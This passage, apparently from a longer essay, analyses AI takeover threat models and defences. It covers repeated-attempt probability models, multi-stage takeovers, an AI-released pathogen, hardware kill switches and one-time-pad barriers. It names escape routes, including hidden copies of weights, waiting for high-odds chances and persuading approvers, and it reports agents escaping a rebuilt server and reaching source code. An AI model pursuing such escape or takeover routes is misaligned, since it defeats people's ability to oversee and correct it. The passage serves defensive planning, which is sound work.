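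If people survive an attempted takeover, the value of the warning depends on what they do with it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose a misaligned AI makes repeated attempts to take control, and each has a probability q of succeeding irreversibly. After each failed attempt, defenders have a probability s of ending the threat for good. If they do not end it, the AI tries again with the same chances. Its probability of eventually succeeding is

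q / (q + (1 − q)s)

In each round, the AI wins with probability q, and the defenders stop the attempt and end the threat with probability (1 − q)s. Any other result leads to another round. The formula therefore gives the probability that the AI wins the round that ends the contest.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds (q) | Eventual success if s = 50% | Eventual success if s = 10% | Eventual success if s = 1% |
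|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 60% | 75% | 94% | 99% |

If defenders stop 99% of attempts, their overall risk depends on how likely they are to end the threat after each failed attempt. If that chance is 50%, the AI eventually succeeds about 2% of the time. If it is only 1%, the AI succeeds about half the time.

What defenders do after a near miss matters about as much as how often they stop an attempt. When q is 1% and s is 10%, either halving q or doubling s cuts the AI's chance of success from about 9% to about 5%. Doubling s may be much easier, because a developer can raise it by deciding in advance who must approve a restart and what evidence they need, whereas halving q could require stronger security at thousands of organisations.

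Stopping an attempt may not end the threat, as OpenAI found when its agents got out through the server the company had just rebuilt. The problem is much worse if an AI has left copies of its weights on computers that nobody can find, because defenders can then stop each attempt without being able to prevent another. In the model, s is then zero, so the AI is certain to succeed given unlimited time, however small q is.

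The model may understate how strongly people would respond to failed takeovers. If q and s are both 1%, the contest lasts about 50 rounds on average, and the public seems very unlikely to watch dozens of attempts fail without demanding stronger measures. But people may mistake an attempt for an accident, and a string of harmless failures could persuade them that their defences work.

Assuming a constant q may also be too optimistic, because the AI could learn from its failures or become more capable between attempts. Suppose q starts at 1% and doubles with each attempt until success is certain. If s is 10%, the AI's chance of eventually succeeding is 59%, up from 9% with a constant q. If s is 50%, it rises only from 2% to 6%. Ending the threat early is therefore especially valuable when the AI improves between attempts.

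The model fails if the AI waits for a good opportunity before its first attempt. If it waits until q is 60%, it wins at least 60% of the time, even if defenders would end the threat after any failure. Defenders then have to keep q low throughout, including for attempts that nobody has made. The AI might make an attempt sooner if it expects to be replaced. Gruetzemacher suggests this is especially likely if the AI finds the easiest routes to power closed.

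### Would a takeover need one success or many?

Optimists can reply that a takeover would require several successes, not one. An AI would probably have to escape its developer's control, obtain computers and money, avoid discovery, and defeat or deceive several governments, and it could fail at any of these. If a takeover had five stages and the AI had an independent 50% chance of completing each, it would complete all five about 3% of the time.

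Human conflicts offer some evidence that a successful attack need not be decisive. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Breaking into a network is much easier than changing the outcome of a war. However, Sulmeyer thinks the main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which he expects AI to relieve. The record of human hackers may therefore be a poor guide to the abilities of a system that could run thousands of expert copies of itself. According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

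Yudkowsky argues that a war does not offer many tries just because it contains many battles. France had countless chances to stop individual German soldiers, but only one chance to avoid defeat in 1940. He is right that winning skirmishes does not give the losing country another try at the war. But the optimists' argument is about how likely the attacker's whole attempt is to succeed, which can be unlikely even if the attempt happens only once. A commenter in the discussion under *Irretrievability* points out that Germany also had only one chance to make its plan work. The attacker's need to get everything right can favour the defenders.

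The five-stage calculation assumes that the AI gets one try at each stage. Suppose instead that it can retry after each failure unless the defenders end the threat first, which they do with probability s. If s is 10%, the AI completes each stage 91% of the time and all five 62% of the time. If s is 50%, it completes all five only 13% of the time. Having many stages therefore protects people well only if a failure usually leads somebody to remove the AI. The July agents failed at most of what they tried, but they still reached Hugging Face's source code.

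An AI could also skip stages that its owners had completed for it. For example, a system that already ran a government's computers would not need to break into them. Or an AI might do enough damage with one weapon to make the remaining stages easy.

### The hardest case: a released pathogen

A released pathogen is the hardest case for a strategy based on response, because it spreads without further help from whoever released it. Even if defenders found the AI responsible and deleted every copy, the epidemic would continue. If cases double every five days, a government that could have isolated 100 patients would have 6,400 to isolate after a 30-day delay.

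The biologist Kevin Esvelt set out a plan for such threats in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), written with human attackers in mind. He wants governments to delay access to dangerous pathogens, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. He also wants them to detect new outbreaks early and equip people to keep working safely while a disease spreads.

He favours detecting outbreaks by reading all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and looking for any sequence that is growing exponentially. Ordinary tests check for known diseases, and they can work very well. In 2022 British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had reported a case of paralysis, but the laboratories were looking for polio. A test for known diseases could miss an engineered one, just as security software that recognises earlier attacks can miss a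 new one.

Wastewater sequencing still takes time to detect a new disease, because one virus accounts for a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage. Suppose it can detect a disease once one person in 1,000 has caught it. In a city of a million people, an outbreak that began with one case and doubled every five days would reach that level after about 50 days. A system ten times as sensitive would detect it about 17 days sooner. Much of the remaining delay is the time the disease takes to infect enough people to be detectable.

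Vaccines would come later still. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to be able to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. For Covid-19, nearly 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's authorisation of the first fully tested vaccine. But even 100 days is 20 doublings at the same rate, enough to turn 1,000 cases into about a billion. In practice the epidemic would slow earlier, as frightened people stayed at home and the virus ran out of people to infect. After the 100 days, factories would still need time to make the vaccine, and clinics would need time to give it to people.

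People therefore need protection that works before anyone has identified the disease. Masks and air filters block many airborne particles, whatever virus they carry, so Buterin's proposals for defending against a biological attack rely partly on clean indoor air. If such measures lengthened the doubling time from five days to 20, the same 1,000 cases would grow to 32,000 in 100 days. If they caused each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average, the outbreak would shrink.

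*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), which Esvelt wrote with three colleagues, distinguishes two dangers that call for different equipment. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a disease spreads so fast and kills so many people that workers may refuse to leave home, and food, water and power may fail. Good protective masks for those workers would keep essential services running, if somebody had stored them beforehand. In a "stealth" pandemic, a disease infects people long before it makes them visibly ill, as HIV does. Stored masks would not help, because nobody would know to put them on. Air cleaning that ran all the time could still reduce the spread of an airborne disease.

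One pathogen alone might not cause extinction, because even a terrible pandemic might leave survivors, especially in remote places. But a misaligned AI could release several pathogens, or attack the survivors while hospitals and governments were failing. Much of the defence has to be in place before the release, so controlling access to the means of making pathogens is very valuable. Gruetzemacher proposes monitoring the production equipment for bioengineering, and points out that this would also make biological weapons harder for terrorists to obtain.

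### What must defenders harden in advance?

Gruetzemacher wants governments to list every way a loss of control could become irreversible, and then to change the world so that reversing it would be "extremely costly" but possible. For this purpose, he assumes that an AI has already escaped and looks for conditions that would still let people regain control.

In his first example, robots require regular cryptographic authorisation from computers that people control, and the check is built into the hardware so that software cannot override it. An AI that seized an army of robots would lose them when the authorisation ran out. In his second, power stations and grids have physical shutdown controls that nobody can disable over a network, and restarting them could require two people to prove their identity in person. Each measure would guarantee that people could later regain control of the robots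 or the power supply, even if the AI outwitted them for a time.

Gruetzemacher admits that these examples need much more technical detail, that compiling a complete list would take many experts continuing work, and that no organisation is an obvious choice to run it. Many of the measures would also have to be used worldwide. If one country built robots without the authorisation check, an AI could use those. He also warns governments not to design the measures around human attackers, since an adversarial AI may find weaknesses that people would not.

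The most promising barriers may be those that do not depend on outwitting the AI. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose building defences on limits that intelligence cannot remove, such as the laws of physics and the mathematics of information. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment against stray radio signals, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad.

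A one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length, which the sender never uses again. Suppose Alice sends the code 417 using the key 268. She adds each pair of digits and drops any tens, which gives 675. Bob subtracts the key in the same way to recover 417. If AIvan intercepts 675, it learns nothing about the code except its length, because every code from 000 to 999 would give 675 with exactly one of the 1,000 possible keys, and all the keys are equally likely. Greater intelligence or a faster computer would not help AIvan. It would have to steal the key, or persuade Alice or Bob to reveal it.

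Persuasion is harder to rule out, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI could not rely on it, and that trying it would risk exposure. Persuasion is less likely to work if several people must approve an action. An AI with an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three people has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three. But if there is a 2% chance that it has an argument or threat that would work on anyone, its chance of success cannot fall below 2%, however many people must agree. Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe the feasibility of their approach as a hypothesis, and do not promise perfect containment. They expect the barriers to use up the AI's time, computing power and energy, and to make somebody more likely to notice the attack.

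*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on their report, objects that people have already beaten several of these barriers. The Stuxnet malware reached computers that had no connection to the internet, and people can defeat encryption by tricking someone who has the key. The mathematics behind a one-time pad is still sound, but it protects only one part of a system that also contains people and equipment. The commentary also doubts that anyone could protect every weapon, water supply, power station and self-driving car, and expects the work to take years. It still supports trying, because a barrier around a dangerous target works against any AI, including one whose safeguards a criminal has removed.

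*Option control*, an essay on preventing AI takeover, describes the ideal as an AI with no option that has a non-trivial chance of leading to takeover. In the repeated-attempt model, this means keeping q close to zero, so that the AI's motives and patience no longer affect whether it takes over. The essay examines the view that only another superintelligent AI could achieve this. If so, the defence again depends on an AI that people can trust. Barriers based on physical limits are attractive partly because they might avoid that dependence, at least for some targets.

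Defenders cannot apply such barriers everywhere. Ordinary protection is enough for most office computers, because defenders can rebuild them, as Maersk did. The strongest barriers should go where an attack would finish before anyone could respond, or where nobody could repair the damage. That puts nuclear weapons, the means of making pathogens, and the weights of very capable models near the top. Large power transformers come lower, because utilities can limit the harm from losing them by storing spares.

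The systems needed for response and recovery also belong near the top, even if they look unimportant from day to day. These include backups, the controls for shutting down data centres, and a way for responders to communicate when the network is down. An attack on them may do no immediate harm, but it can make the next recoverable failure permanent, as the faulty update did for Viking 1. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports that researchers have repeatedly concluded that people must develop such tools and plans long before a crisis.
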